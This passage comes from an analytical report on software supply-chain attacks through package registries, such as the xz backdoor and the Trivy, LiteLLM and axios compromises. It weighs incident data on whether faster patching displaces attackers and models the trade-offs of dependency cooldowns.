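Key theft is therefore a poor replacement for an exploit, because it doesn't give the attacker a way into the victim's machine. A signature only makes a file look safer once it has arrived. Signatures are more useful to criminals who switch to deceiving people, as Fox Tempest's customers did with their advertisements. Fox Tempest's trade was under way by May 2025, almost a year before the surge in fixes for AI-found flaws, so faster patching can't have started it.

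## How have package registries spread malicious updates?

On a package registry such as npm or PyPI, a publisher's password or access token can be enough to spread a malicious update. An attacker can use it to release a new version of the publisher's package, which other people's tools will fetch from the registry as a normal update. An attacker who has only a stolen signing key still needs a way to deliver the malicious file.

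### How new versions spread without anyone choosing them

Developers often accept a range of versions of a dependency instead of one exact version. Version numbers usually have three parts, as in 1.4.0, and by convention only a change in the first part should break anything. A developer may therefore accept every version from 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. If version 1.4.1 comes out tomorrow, the next fresh installation will include it without anyone's approval. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that most dependency rules accept new releases this way.

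Much of the installing is automated. Software companies use systems that rebuild and test their products, often on a blank computer that downloads every component again. npm, PyPI and the main registries for Java and .NET served 9.8 trillion downloads in 2025, according to Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026). Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, attributes most of this traffic to automated and wasteful downloading. GitHub's bot, Dependabot, also proposes updates automatically. In a study that Tanaka and colleagues cite, 56% of Dependabot schedules were daily, and other automated tools accepted about 8% of its proposals.

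A lock file lists the exact version and fingerprint of every component, so a new version is installed only when a person or a bot changes the list. Without a lock file, every installation can bring in new code.

A popular package can reach thousands of other projects. Many packages can also run code during installation, so malware can steal passwords from a build system before anyone uses the package.

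### Lookalike packages and hijacked ones

Most malicious packages are new, and many have misleading names, like the Browserify imitation. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) contrasts these with malware that attackers insert into widely used packages. Only inserting malware into a trusted package attacks an update channel, because the victims chose the right package and then received a bad version.

Hijacked trusted packages spread malware much faster than packages that are malicious from the start. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight packages of the second kind, which together took from August 2023 to October 2026 to reach 40,000 downloads, about a thousand a month. When attackers hijacked LiteLLM, a popular Python package, in March 2026, the malicious versions were downloaded over 119,000 times within hours. Downloads are a poor measure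 of victims, since one build system may download the same package hundreds of times, but this effect is far too small to explain the difference.

Some malicious packages are new to the registry but work like malicious updates for the victim. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* (2026) reports a campaign of 176 npm packages that used very high version numbers to displace companies' internal packages. An installer that selects the highest version number can install a stranger's package as an update to the company's own.

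### Attackers who became maintainers

In 2018 a volunteer took over event-stream, an npm package with about two million downloads a week, from its original developer, who no longer used it. In September the volunteer added a new dependency, which in October received code written to steal bitcoin from users of Copay, a digital wallet that included event-stream. Developers noticed about seven weeks later, in late November. The code did nothing harmful in other programs, which helps explain why it went undetected for so long in such a popular package.

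The contributor behind the xz backdoor, who used the name Jia Tan, was far more patient. Jia Tan began sending in improvements in 2021 and was publishing releases by 2023. The versions with the backdoor came out on 24 February and 9 March 2024. On 29 March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, revealed the backdoor after investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual.

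Unlike event-stream, xz reaches most of its users through Linux distributions. When Freund discovered the attack, the altered versions were in test editions of Debian and Fedora, but not in the stable editions that most servers run. Stable editions adopt new versions slowly, which protected nearly everyone.

### Stolen accounts and self-spreading malware

On 8 September 2025 a maintainer followed a link in an email that appeared to come from npm and entered his login details on a fake page. The attackers used them to release malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The best known were chalk, which colours text, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. The malware redirected cryptocurrency payments made in web browsers. The malicious versions were available for about two hours, and the attackers seem to have made only a few hundred dollars.

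Shai-Hulud, which Sonatype describes as the first self-replicating malware on npm, appeared about a week later. It stole npm tokens from the machines of developers who installed it and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which could spread it to other developers in the same way. It reached more than 500 packages within days.

A new variant followed on 24 November. Sonatype lists 49 packages for this second wave, but that is probably an early count, because other security companies later found several hundred.

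### Trivy, LiteLLM and Telnyx, March 2026

Trivy searches software for known vulnerabilities, and many companies run it automatically whenever they build a program. The machines it runs on often hold passwords for the company's other systems. In this case, the attackers got in through a tool that helps companies patch faster.

*Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maker Aqua Security, reports that in late February attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's automated processes and stole an access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

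The attackers also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy during automated builds on GitHub. Builds set to use an old, trusted version received the attackers' code instead, so avoiding new releases did not protect users. The code stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

Aqua Security says the team contained the attack in about three hours, but it also lists the add-on as exposed for nearly 12 hours. The attackers then got back in and, on 22 March, placed two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry of software packaged with everything it needs to run. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded affected versions between 19 March and the early hours of 23 March. Aqua found no sign of harm to its commercial products, which adopt open-source releases later and only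 after a security review.

Datadog Security Labs' *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to a worm on npm and then to KICS, a code scanner made by Checkmarx. On 24 March the campaign reached LiteLLM, which lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, which LiteLLM's build process used. The attackers uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI and left the public source code untouched.

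Accounts differ on how long those versions were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's two figures are at least consistent with each other. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 downloads a minute across all versions. If the malicious versions had been downloaded 119,000 times in 46 minutes, that would be nearly 2,600 a minute, more than the package's entire usual traffic.

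PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took whatever version was latest. Willison reports that 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them had version rules that would have allowed the malicious release. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which fixes the version of each dependency, were unaffected.

On 27 March the campaign reached the PyPI package of Telnyx, a communications company. The malicious versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

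### axios, March 2026

Four days after the Telnyx attack, attackers hijacked axios, the JavaScript component whose compromise led OpenAI to replace its Mac certificate. Datadog Security Labs (2026) judged that the two attacks used different methods and were probably unrelated, though some accounts treat them as part of the same campaign. In *Batten Down Your Packages*, Google's Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) attribute the axios attack to a North Korean group and link the Trivy campaign to criminals known as TeamPCP.

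In *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2026) quotes the axios maintainer's account of the attack. Over about two weeks, the attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a convincing online workspace with staff profiles that he believes were fake, and arranged a video meeting. During the meeting, a message said that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the computer and his npm account.

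The attackers published the first malicious version at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. Users began reporting it around 01:00, but the attackers used the stolen account to delete the reports from the project's page. Another contributor then alerted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15.

Machines started installing the malicious updates almost at once. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw the first infections after 89 seconds and confirmed at least 135 infected systems among its customers. Vanderlee and Carrera say Google helped affected customers in at least 13 countries.

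The total must be higher but is hard to estimate. The axios package has over 100 million downloads a week, or roughly 1.7 million in the time the malicious versions were available. Only installations that accepted the newest release would have received the malware, and many of those would have been repeat installations by the same build systems.

### The rest of 2026

*Supply chain attack on TanStack* (heise online, 2026) reports that a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud began on 29 April and that the security company Socket suspects TeamPCP is behind it. The campaign first hit packages related to the business-software company SAP. Its largest wave came on 11 May, with 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages, according to the security company Corgea (2026).

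TanStack, a set of tools for building websites, was the best-known victim. Appwrite's *The TanStack npm attack shows how fragile modern JavaScript supply chains can* (2026) relays the project's own account that attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. The attack infected two OpenAI employees' computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* explains that the attackers had hijacked projects' legitimate release systems, so the malicious versions came from the usual source.

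Sonatype describes several more attacks between April and June:

- Attackers took over a publisher's account and released malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a package for training AI models.
- They hijacked packages belonging to Red Hat Cloud Services.
- They added a malicious dependency to packages from Mastra.
- In early June another Shai-Hulud variant, Miasma, spread to hundreds of npm packages. It avoided the installation scripts that defenders had learned to watch and ran its code by another route.

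Another campaign, Atomic Arch, affected about 1,500 packages in a community-run collection for Arch Linux. The attackers targeted packages that, like the Popcorn Time updater, no longer had a maintainer. Abandoned names were also a problem on npm, where a flaw in how projects prove their identity exposed over 1,500 packages to takeover, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026).

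Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes malware that stole cloud credentials and republished itself on npm, RubyGems (Ruby's registry) and PyPI. The infected npm release had valid provenance.

### How long the malicious versions lasted

The table leaves out the self-spreading campaigns, because each infected package was available for a different length of time.

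| Case | How the attackers could publish | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Volunteered to take over the package | About seven weeks |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Earned the maintainer's trust | About five weeks |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | Phishing | About two hours |
| Trivy, 2026 | Stolen token, incompletely replaced credentials | 3 to 12 hours on GitHub; longer on Docker Hub |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Credentials probably stolen through Trivy | 40 minutes to 2½ hours |
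| Telnyx, 2026 | Credentials stolen in the same campaign | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| axios, 2026 | Control of the maintainer's computer | About three hours |

Attackers who had become maintainers stayed hidden for weeks, while those who stole access stayed hidden for only hours. The malicious code in event-stream and xz had a narrow purpose, and the attackers tried to keep it from disturbing anyone else. Malware that steals passwords from every machine is much easier to notice. Vanderlee and Carrera similarly say that attacks on vendors' own update systems take far more planning but usually go undetected for longer. A table of known cases leaves out any patient attackers who haven't been found.

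When an attack lasts only a few hours, almost all the victims are people and machines that install new versions immediately. Cooldowns therefore delay installing a release until it has been public for a few days.

### How one theft leads to another

Developers' computers and build systems often hold the credentials needed to publish other packages. An attacker who steals those credentials can hijack those packages, infect their users and steal more credentials. PyPI expects this cycle to continue as long as it yields useful credentials.

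Epidemiologists describe a disease by the number of people each patient infects, and the same idea works here. Let R be the average number of further packages that attackers hijack with credentials stolen through one hijacked package. As a rough approximation,

R = machines that install the malicious version × share of them that hold a usable publishing credential × share of those credentials that attackers use before the owners cancel them

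Suppose 1,000 machines install the malicious version, 1% hold a usable credential, and attackers use a fifth of those credentials in time. Each hijacked package then leads to two more, so R is 2, and the number of newly hijacked packages doubles each round until someone intervenes. If R is one half, the cascade dies out, and each original theft leads to about two hijacked packages, counting the first.

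This formula does not include how fast companies patch known flaws, so attacks on registries can increase even if patching is no faster than before and no attacker has given up on exploits. But automatic updating raises the number of machines that install a malicious version, which is part of the formula. Amplification can therefore increase the number of incidents as well as the number of victims in each.

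Defenders can lower R by withdrawing bad releases sooner and cancelling credentials promptly. Trivy's team disclosed the first theft more than two weeks before the malicious release, but the few credentials it overlooked were enough to make the release possible. PyPI recommends replacing long-lived tokens with ones that expire quickly, because an attacker can use a stolen long-lived token much later.

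Cascades also make attack counts harder to interpret. The hijacks of KICS, LiteLLM and Telnyx all followed from the hijack of Trivy, so the four incidents are weak evidence that attackers chose the update channel four separate times. A worm can add hundreds of packages to the count after a single decision by its makers.

Some of the stolen credentials go to other criminals. Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP sold stolen data and worked with ransomware and extortion groups. A break-in that looks like ordinary password theft may therefore have begun with a malicious update.

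### What the counts of malicious packages include

Sonatype recorded 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, which brought its total since 2019 to 1,233,219. More than 99% of the 2025 packages were on npm. Few of the packages were malicious updates, though people often cite figures like these as evidence that supply-chain attacks are surging.

Sonatype classed 55.9% of the packages as repository abuse, in which people flood a registry with junk, for instance to earn cryptocurrency rewards or attract clicks on spam links. Another 27.5% were "potentially unwanted" packages, which include empty ones and demonstrations with passwords left in the code. About 14%, or some 65,000, steal information, install further malware or open backdoors, and many of those are lookalikes rather than hijacked packages.

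IndonesianFoods, a spam campaign in November 2025, produced 169,538 packages, or 37% of Sonatype's yearly figure if Sonatype counted them all. Shai-Hulud's first wave endangered users of trusted software far more but contributed just over 500 packages, or about 0.1%.

The counts for 2026 are also a poor guide to risk. Sonatype (2026) recorded 21,764 malicious packages in the first three months of the year, about a fifth of the average quarter in 2025, even though the Trivy, LiteLLM and axios attacks happened in those months. The running total had passed 1.8 million by the end of June, but Sonatype's totals do not all start from the same year, so subtracting one from another does not give a reliable count for the months in between. Sonatype itself warns against measuring risk by volume alone.

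Vanderlee and Carrera cite another count by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, in which malicious packages rose by 1,444% from 2024 to 2025. Mass spam could easily account for much of that rise too. Their own judgement, which is based on incidents, is more useful here. They are highly confident that very large attacks through open-source packages grew significantly in 2025 and early 2026, while attacks on vendors' source code or update systems remained rare.

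## Do incident data show that attackers have moved?

Large attacks through package registries became more common in 2025 and early 2026, but break-ins through software flaws also increased. Those break-ins should have declined if attackers had turned to registries because faster patching made known flaws less useful.

### Break-ins through software flaws

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025. The table shows how attackers first got in, alongside figures from the previous edition. It leaves out breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access.

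| Way in | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| Stolen credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Pretexting | about 6% | 6% |

Pretexting means deceiving someone with an invented story, usually in a live conversation such as a phone call. For the 2026 edition, Verizon added pretexting to its list of ways attackers get in. This lowered the figure for stolen credentials because the two often overlap. Without the change, that figure would have fallen only to 16%.

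Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives a similar figure from the company's own investigations in 2025. Exploits were the way in for 32% of intrusions, making them the most common entry method for the sixth year running.

Both companies count zero-days and n-days together, though only n-days should lose value when owners patch faster. Verizon does have some evidence on n-days, from 991 flaws on CISA's list that attackers had used in the previous 12 months. Attackers went after nearly half of them almost every day, and 80% of that half dated from before 2024. Attackers can automate these attempts with very little effort, so the figures show that they still try old flaws, but not how often they succeed.

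Attackers were still using known flaws in 2026, and using them quickly. Of the attacks CrowdStrike (2026) saw from January to June on flaws with published exploit code, 88% came within 48 hours of the code's release. An attacker whose exploits stop working sooner can use them sooner, which is much easier than breaking into a supplier.

Verizon's figures are also a poor test of displacement, because companies were patching more slowly in that period. If the economic argument for substitution is right, slower patching makes known flaws more profitable, so attackers should have moved towards them and away from suppliers. Attackers did use flaws more, but attacks on suppliers grew too, so something other than patching speed was probably driving the supplier attacks.

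### What Verizon's 48% counts

Verizon found third parties involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier and 15% the year before that. This looks like a surge in attacks on suppliers, but Verizon's definition covers three quite different situations:

- Attackers used a flaw in a supplier's product, or put a backdoor into the product, as at SolarWinds.
- Attackers took an organisation's data from a supplier that stored it, either by breaking into the supplier or by using the organisation's stolen login.
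- Attackers broke into a supplier and used its connection to the organisation, or credentials it held, to get in.

Only the backdoors in the first item are malicious updates. The rest of that item covers most of the ordinary exploits in Verizon's data, because most organisations run software written by others. If a company leaves a known flaw in its firewall unpatched and criminals steal data through it, Verizon counts that as a third-party breach. The 48% therefore includes break-ins that should become rarer if attackers are moving to update channels.

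A rough calculation shows how much this matters. About 6,200 breaches in the 2026 edition began with an exploit, and about 10,700 involved a third party. If between half and all of the exploits count as third-party breaches, they make up roughly 30–60% of the total. The breakdown by industry in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) fits this:

| Industry | Began with an exploit | Involved a third party |
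|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 38% | 61% |
| Education | 34% | 40% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 34% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 32% |

The four industries rank in the same order in both columns, as we would expect if exploits account for much of the third-party figure, but four is a small sample.

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) introduced the measure and admitted that including exploits was controversial. Dark Reading's *Supply Chain Breaches Up 68% Year Over Year, According to DBIR* (2024) said the figures had "as much to do with accounting as attacking". In that article, Alex Pinto, who leads the Verizon study, defended including exploits by arguing that a customer who keeps having to patch a vendor's products may have chosen the wrong vendor. That is useful advice for a company choosing software, but including exploits makes the measure unsuitable for tracking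 attacks on update channels.

In that first year the third-party share was 15% of roughly 10,000 breaches, or about 1,500. Verizon linked 1,567 breach notifications to the MOVEit zero-day. If most of those were included in the third-party share, that one campaign, which involved no malicious update, would account for nearly all of it.

The measure can also understate attacks on update channels. Verizon records a breach only when data has definitely reached an unauthorised person. The cPGuard attacker is known to have taken files from only about 1% of the servers that ran the false update, so the attack might add a few dozen breaches to Verizon's count. The CCleaner attack would add hardly any, since the attackers pursued only a tiny share of the users they reached.

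### Did the rise follow faster patching?

Spam distorts counts of malicious packages, so the best evidence of when the rise began comes from investigators. Google's researchers saw significant growth in very large open-source attacks during 2025. CrowdStrike called supply-chain attacks a defining tactic of that year. Its main example was a North Korean group that stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency using tampered software from a supplier. In another report in August 2026, CrowdStrike described attackers' interest in suppliers and developers as a continuing trend, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026).

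The rise in supplier attacks was therefore under way well before the surge in fixes for AI-found flaws in April 2026. Faster patching could have added to it since then. If so, supplier attacks should have grown faster after April than before, but Verizon's and Mandiant's breach shares end in 2025, so they can't show whether that happened. Break-ins through software flaws and attacks through suppliers grew over the same period, but the data so far don't show that one caused the other.

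### Are the fastest-patched products the worst affected?

If faster patching pushes attackers towards update channels, the effect should be strongest where patching has sped up most. Chrome is the clearest example of faster patching, but none of the eight vendor takeovers compared earlier involved a browser or an operating system. They involved accounting software, a disk cleaner, a text editor and similar products.

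This is weak evidence against displacement, because Google presumably guards its update servers far better than a small vendor does. An attacker who gave up on exploiting Chrome's flaws would be more likely to attack a smaller program on the same computers. To test for displacement, we would therefore have to check whether malicious updates increasingly reach people whose browsers and operating systems are up to date. Published accounts of these attacks rarely include that information.

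The largest attacks on package registries have grown, as the prediction implies, but faster patching may not be the cause. Build systems were fetching new versions within minutes long before AI sped up patching, so criminals had a reason to attack registries whether or not their old exploits still worked.

Cloud services probably also get fixes quickly. *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (Coker, 2026) reports that attackers now prefer cloud services and are continuing to shift towards attacks on identities, which means logging in as a real user. In a 2025 campaign that Verizon describes, attackers stole login tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the sales platform Salesforce, and used them to copy customers' data from Salesforce without needing a flaw in Salesforce or a malicious update.

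This fits Schneier's expectation that better software would push attackers towards people and passwords. But companies have also moved a lot of data to cloud services, and attackers would have followed it there anyway.

### Have the same groups switched?

Overall breach shares can't show whether any attacker changed methods. Suppose one group uses exploits and another steals passwords, and each breaks into 50 companies a year. If AI lets the first group break into 100, exploits' share of break-ins rises from 50% to 67%, even though neither group has changed methods. Verizon also anonymises its cases, so nobody can track a particular group in its data.

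CrowdStrike found that groups linked to China attacked critical flaws within 24 hours of the release of exploit code. A North Korean group that CrowdStrike calls STARDUST CHOLLIMA added a malicious component to 131 packages from Mastra, which makes tools for building AI agents.

Neither finding shows that attackers have switched methods. Hackers linked to North Korea had already compromised 3CX in 2023, and the suspected Chinese attacks on CCleaner, ASUS and Notepad++ suggest that China's hackers have used both methods for years.

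Criminals who attack large numbers of machines would be a better test, because faster patching should hurt them most. TeamPCP, the group linked to the Trivy attack, is the obvious one to study, but the Trivy attackers stole their first token in late February 2026, before the surge in AI-written fixes. Even if TeamPCP had previously relied on known flaws, that surge can't explain its move to attacking suppliers.

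Settling the question would require comparing what each attacker group did before and after patching sped up. CrowdStrike is well placed to do this because it tracks more than 290 named groups and its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) sorts intrusions by attacker.

### From email to the telephone

Mandiant reports a different shift that looks much more like displacement. Email phishing fell from 14% of the intrusions it investigated in 2024 to 6% in 2025. Voice phishing, in which the attacker calls the victim, rose to 11% and became the second most common way for attackers to get in.

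Kutscher attributes the change to better automated defences against email. A filter can inspect an email before anyone reads it, but no comparable filter screens calls to employees, and a caller can adapt to what the employee says. Kutscher also names a group, UNC3944, which calls companies' IT help desks to get past multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. In this case the old method declined as a defence improved, a closely related method grew, and investigators can say who uses it, but the evidence for a move to update channels has none of these features.

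Some doubt remains about this shift. Verizon's shares for phishing and pretexting hardly changed between the two editions. Its phishing category also includes text messages, which may hide a fall in email phishing. Mandiant counts only its own investigations, so the shift may be strongest among the kinds of organisations that hire it. It reports shares rather than totals, so the number of phishing emails may not have fallen at all.

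The case is still a useful comparison. Like the criminals who replaced macros with shortcut files, the phishers chose a method close to the one they knew.

### Other explanations for the rise

AI may be making attacks on suppliers easier, along with every other kind of attack. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) summarises a study by Verizon and Anthropic of 793 users whom Anthropic had penalised for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 known attack techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique that was rare in existing malware. If AI mainly speeds up familiar work, it should help both people who write exploits and people who hijack packages, so both kinds of attack should grow together.

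They did grow together in 2025, but Kutscher does not consider it a year in which AI directly caused breaches. AI is a more plausible cause in 2026, when models became far better at finding and exploiting flaws. OPSSHIELD blamed AI for the speed of the cPGuard attack, though on thin evidence. Verizon warned that its assessment might be out of date by publication, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

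Stolen developer credentials explain more of the known cases. *Intel 471 Warns of Expanding Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that attackers increasingly target developers' identities and the automated systems that build software. Mandiant found malware that used AI tools already installed on a victim's computer to look for GitHub and npm tokens. Owners took a median of 94 days to cancel leaked secrets that researchers found in GitHub repositories, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

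One theft can lead to others, however quickly companies patch. According to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026), TeamPCP also got into a GitHub employee's computer through a malicious code editor add-on and copied about 3,800 internal repositories.

The fall in Verizon's share for stolen credentials doesn't necessarily contradict this explanation, because its dataset grew by about 80% in a year. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 16% on the old categories, but their number rose by roughly 30%. The share also describes only how attackers entered the victim's own systems, so if criminals use a developer's token to publish a malicious update, the developer's customers may appear in the data under another category.

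More software also updates itself now, which gives attackers more channels to choose from and more victims for each successful attack. This probably explains part of the growing harm, but nobody can measure how much without figures on how many products update automatically each year.

Finally, investigators now learn about a larger share of attacks. For its 2026 edition, Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns. Criminals who use one flaw against hundreds of companies and publish the victims' names are especially easy to count this way, so the rise in exploitation from 20% to 31% may partly reflect this change in collection. Counts of attacks on update channels face a similar problem, because the EU's new reporting duty for manufacturers should raise them even if the number of attacks stays the same.

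### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations can all be true at once, but each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Break-ins through known flaws | Attacks through update channels | Where the change should be greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching displaces attackers | Fall | Rise afterwards | Among attackers who relied on flaws in quickly patched products |
| AI makes all attacks cheaper | Rise | Rise at the same time | Wherever AI saves attackers the most work |
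| Developers' credentials are easier to steal | Little change | Rise after large credential thefts | Among publishers with long-lived passwords or tokens |
| More software updates itself | Little change | More victims per attack | Among products that have recently begun to update automatically |
| Reporting has improved | Rise in the records | Rise in the records | Where new reporting rules or data sources begin |

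The most useful comparison would be between products whose users began patching faster in 2026, such as browsers, and products whose users did not, such as hospital equipment. If AI is making all attacks easier, exploits of known flaws should increase against both. If faster patching is displacing attackers, those exploits should decrease against browsers, and the groups that used them should appear in other attacks.

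Verizon could help by reporting malicious updates separately from exploited flaws in suppliers' products, and n-days separately from zero-days. If Verizon keeps to its usual calendar, its next report will cover November 2025 to October 2026, including about six months after the surge in AI-written fixes began. The EU's reports will take longer to become useful because the first year's figures will have no earlier year for comparison.

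## Is it safer to install an update at once or to wait?

Waiting a week to install each update avoids most malicious releases, but it also leaves the old flaws unfixed for a week longer.

### Putting numbers on a delay

The risk of waiting d days is roughly

m × u(d) + v × e(d)

where m is the rate of malicious releases, u(d) is the share of them that nobody has detected after d days, v is the rate at which releases fix flaws, and e(d) is the chance that attackers have used such a flaw against the machine by day d. The first half falls as the wait gets longer, and the second half rises.

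Package registries provide the best figures for u(d). *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 41 malicious releases that attackers had published with stolen credentials since 2018. Most disappeared within hours, so a one-day wait would have avoided 36 of them and a seven-day wait 40. In a larger set of 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages, 76% had a public warning within a day, 83% within seven days and 90% within thirty. The larger set is probably more representative, because the 41 come from well-documented attacks, though npm may have removed some versions before anyone published the warning. Neither set includes malicious releases that nobody has found.

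The table below uses the larger set. Its other inputs are only illustrative:

- One release in 10,000 is malicious.
- One ordinary release in 50 fixes a flaw, and each day without that fix carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful attack.
- An urgent fix always repairs a flaw that attackers are already using, and each day without it carries a 1 in 100 chance.

| Wait | Ordinary release: harm from malicious code | Ordinary release: harm from unfixed flaws | Ordinary release: total | Urgent fix: total |
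|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 day | 24 | 2 | 26 | about 10,000 |
| 7 days | 17 | 14 | 31 | about 68,000 |
| 30 days | 10 | 60 | 70 | about 260,000 |

The figures are compromised machines per million installations. For an ordinary release, waiting a day removes about three quarters of the risk, and waiting a week removes nearly as much. After a month, more than half of that reduction is lost. For the urgent fix, waiting even one day makes a compromise about a hundred times more likely.

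Installing the urgent fix at once would still be safer even if the inputs were quite far off. Waiting a day avoids 76 malicious installations per million, so it is safer only if the chance of an attack during that day is below about one in 13,000. If a malicious release did ten times as much damage as an exploited flaw, the best wait for an ordinary release would lengthen to a few weeks, but installing the urgent fix at once would still be about ten times safer than waiting a day. Attacks that began before the fix came out add the same amount to every row, so they don't change which wait is best.

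A blog post called *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* uses a similar model and argues against waiting. It assumes a team that updates its components once a week, learns of 25 flaws in them a year, and might install one malicious release every ten years. An eight-day wait raises the team's exposure to known flaws from 25 days a year to 200 and prevents about one compromise every 69 years. The wait is worthwhile only if a compromise does at least as much harm as 12,000 days of exposure to a known flaw.

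Most of the disagreement comes from the post's assumptions that the team updates weekly, and so already misses many short-lived malicious releases, and that waiting delays security fixes along with all other updates. For a build system that fetches new versions at once, the post's formula gives a threshold of about 2,200 days instead of 12,000. If nine in ten security fixes also skip the wait, the threshold falls to about 220. The post partly allows for this, since it treats a one-day wait as having no downside for a team that checks for flaws daily, and it calls for tools that let security fixes through. It also warns that its inputs are guesses and its threshold is accurate to about one significant figure.

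### Slow updaters and state-backed attackers

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, used real attacks to measure how delaying updates affects an organisation's risk. They collected public reports on about 350 campaigns from 2008 to 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled groups that pursue chosen targets, often for a government. They then worked out, month by month, which versions of five programs (Microsoft Office, Java, and Adobe's Acrobat Reader, Air and Flash Player) an organisation would have had under different updating habits. For each habit, they counted how many of the campaigns that exploited these programs could have succeeded.

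| Habit | Updates installed in 12 years | Campaigns that could have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Every update at once | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every update, a month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only when someone has published a flaw in the installed version, a month late | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every update, seven months late | 337 | 86–88% |

The reports usually gave only the month of an attack. When an update was released in the same month, the lower figures assume it came before the attack, and the higher figures assume it came after. Using the lower figures, waiting a month to update raised the odds of compromise (the chance that a campaign succeeds divided by the chance that it fails) about fivefold. If the attack always came first within the month, updating at once would have been little better than waiting.

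For waits of a day or a week, Di Tizio and colleagues can only narrow the risk to between 22% and 58%. Five of the campaigns came through a compromised supplier, but the study's comparison of update habits counts only exploited flaws, so it can't show how many malicious updates a slower organisation would have avoided.

Two of the three researchers later used these results to question updating itself in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (Massacci and Di Tizio, 2023). More than half of the campaigns exploited no software flaw and mostly relied on deceptive emails. An organisation that needs a month to test each update got about the same protection from 44 updates as from 357. They also complain that vendors mix fixes with new features, so customers cannot take one without the other. One WhatsApp update fixed a critical flaw that a spyware company had been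 exploiting, but its release note was about sticker size. Because updates can also let attackers in, as happened with SolarWinds, they call for a "right to not update" and argue that software makers should bear the cost of their defects.

The same data support installing fixes promptly. Of the campaigns that exploited flaws, 77% used at least one that was already public. The two organisations that fared the same despite different update habits had both waited a month, and the one that updated at once did much better under the favourable assumption. The results therefore support installing fewer updates, but give little support for delaying fixes.

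An organisation might do best by installing security fixes immediately and delaying other updates. Di Tizio and colleagues did not test this approach, because every organisation in their comparison that acted only on published flaws also waited at least a month. Some updates repair a flaw before anyone has published it, and an organisation that delayed routine updates could miss that early protection.

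Fear of malicious updates can delay the urgent fixes too. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) warns that supply-chain attacks, or even news of them, will make companies test patches for longer, and that some teams may advise against patching altogether. On the illustrative figures above, delaying or skipping urgent fixes would add much more risk than it avoided.

### How cooldowns became a default

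The first cooldowns had little to do with attackers. Renovate, a tool that proposes updates to a project's components, introduced a waiting period in 2019 because npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, which could break projects that had already adopted it. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of these settings, the update service Depfu added a similar delay that year so that its users would receive fewer proposals.

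In 2025 security became the main reason to wait. GitHub gave Dependabot an optional cooldown in July, and the package managers pnpm, Yarn and Bun added their own by October. In November the engineer William Woodruff made the general case for them in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). Of the ten supply-chain attacks he looked at, eight lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have stopped them. A fourteen-day wait would have stopped nine. He also argued that cooldowns cost almost nothing, since most developers already had a tool that offered one.

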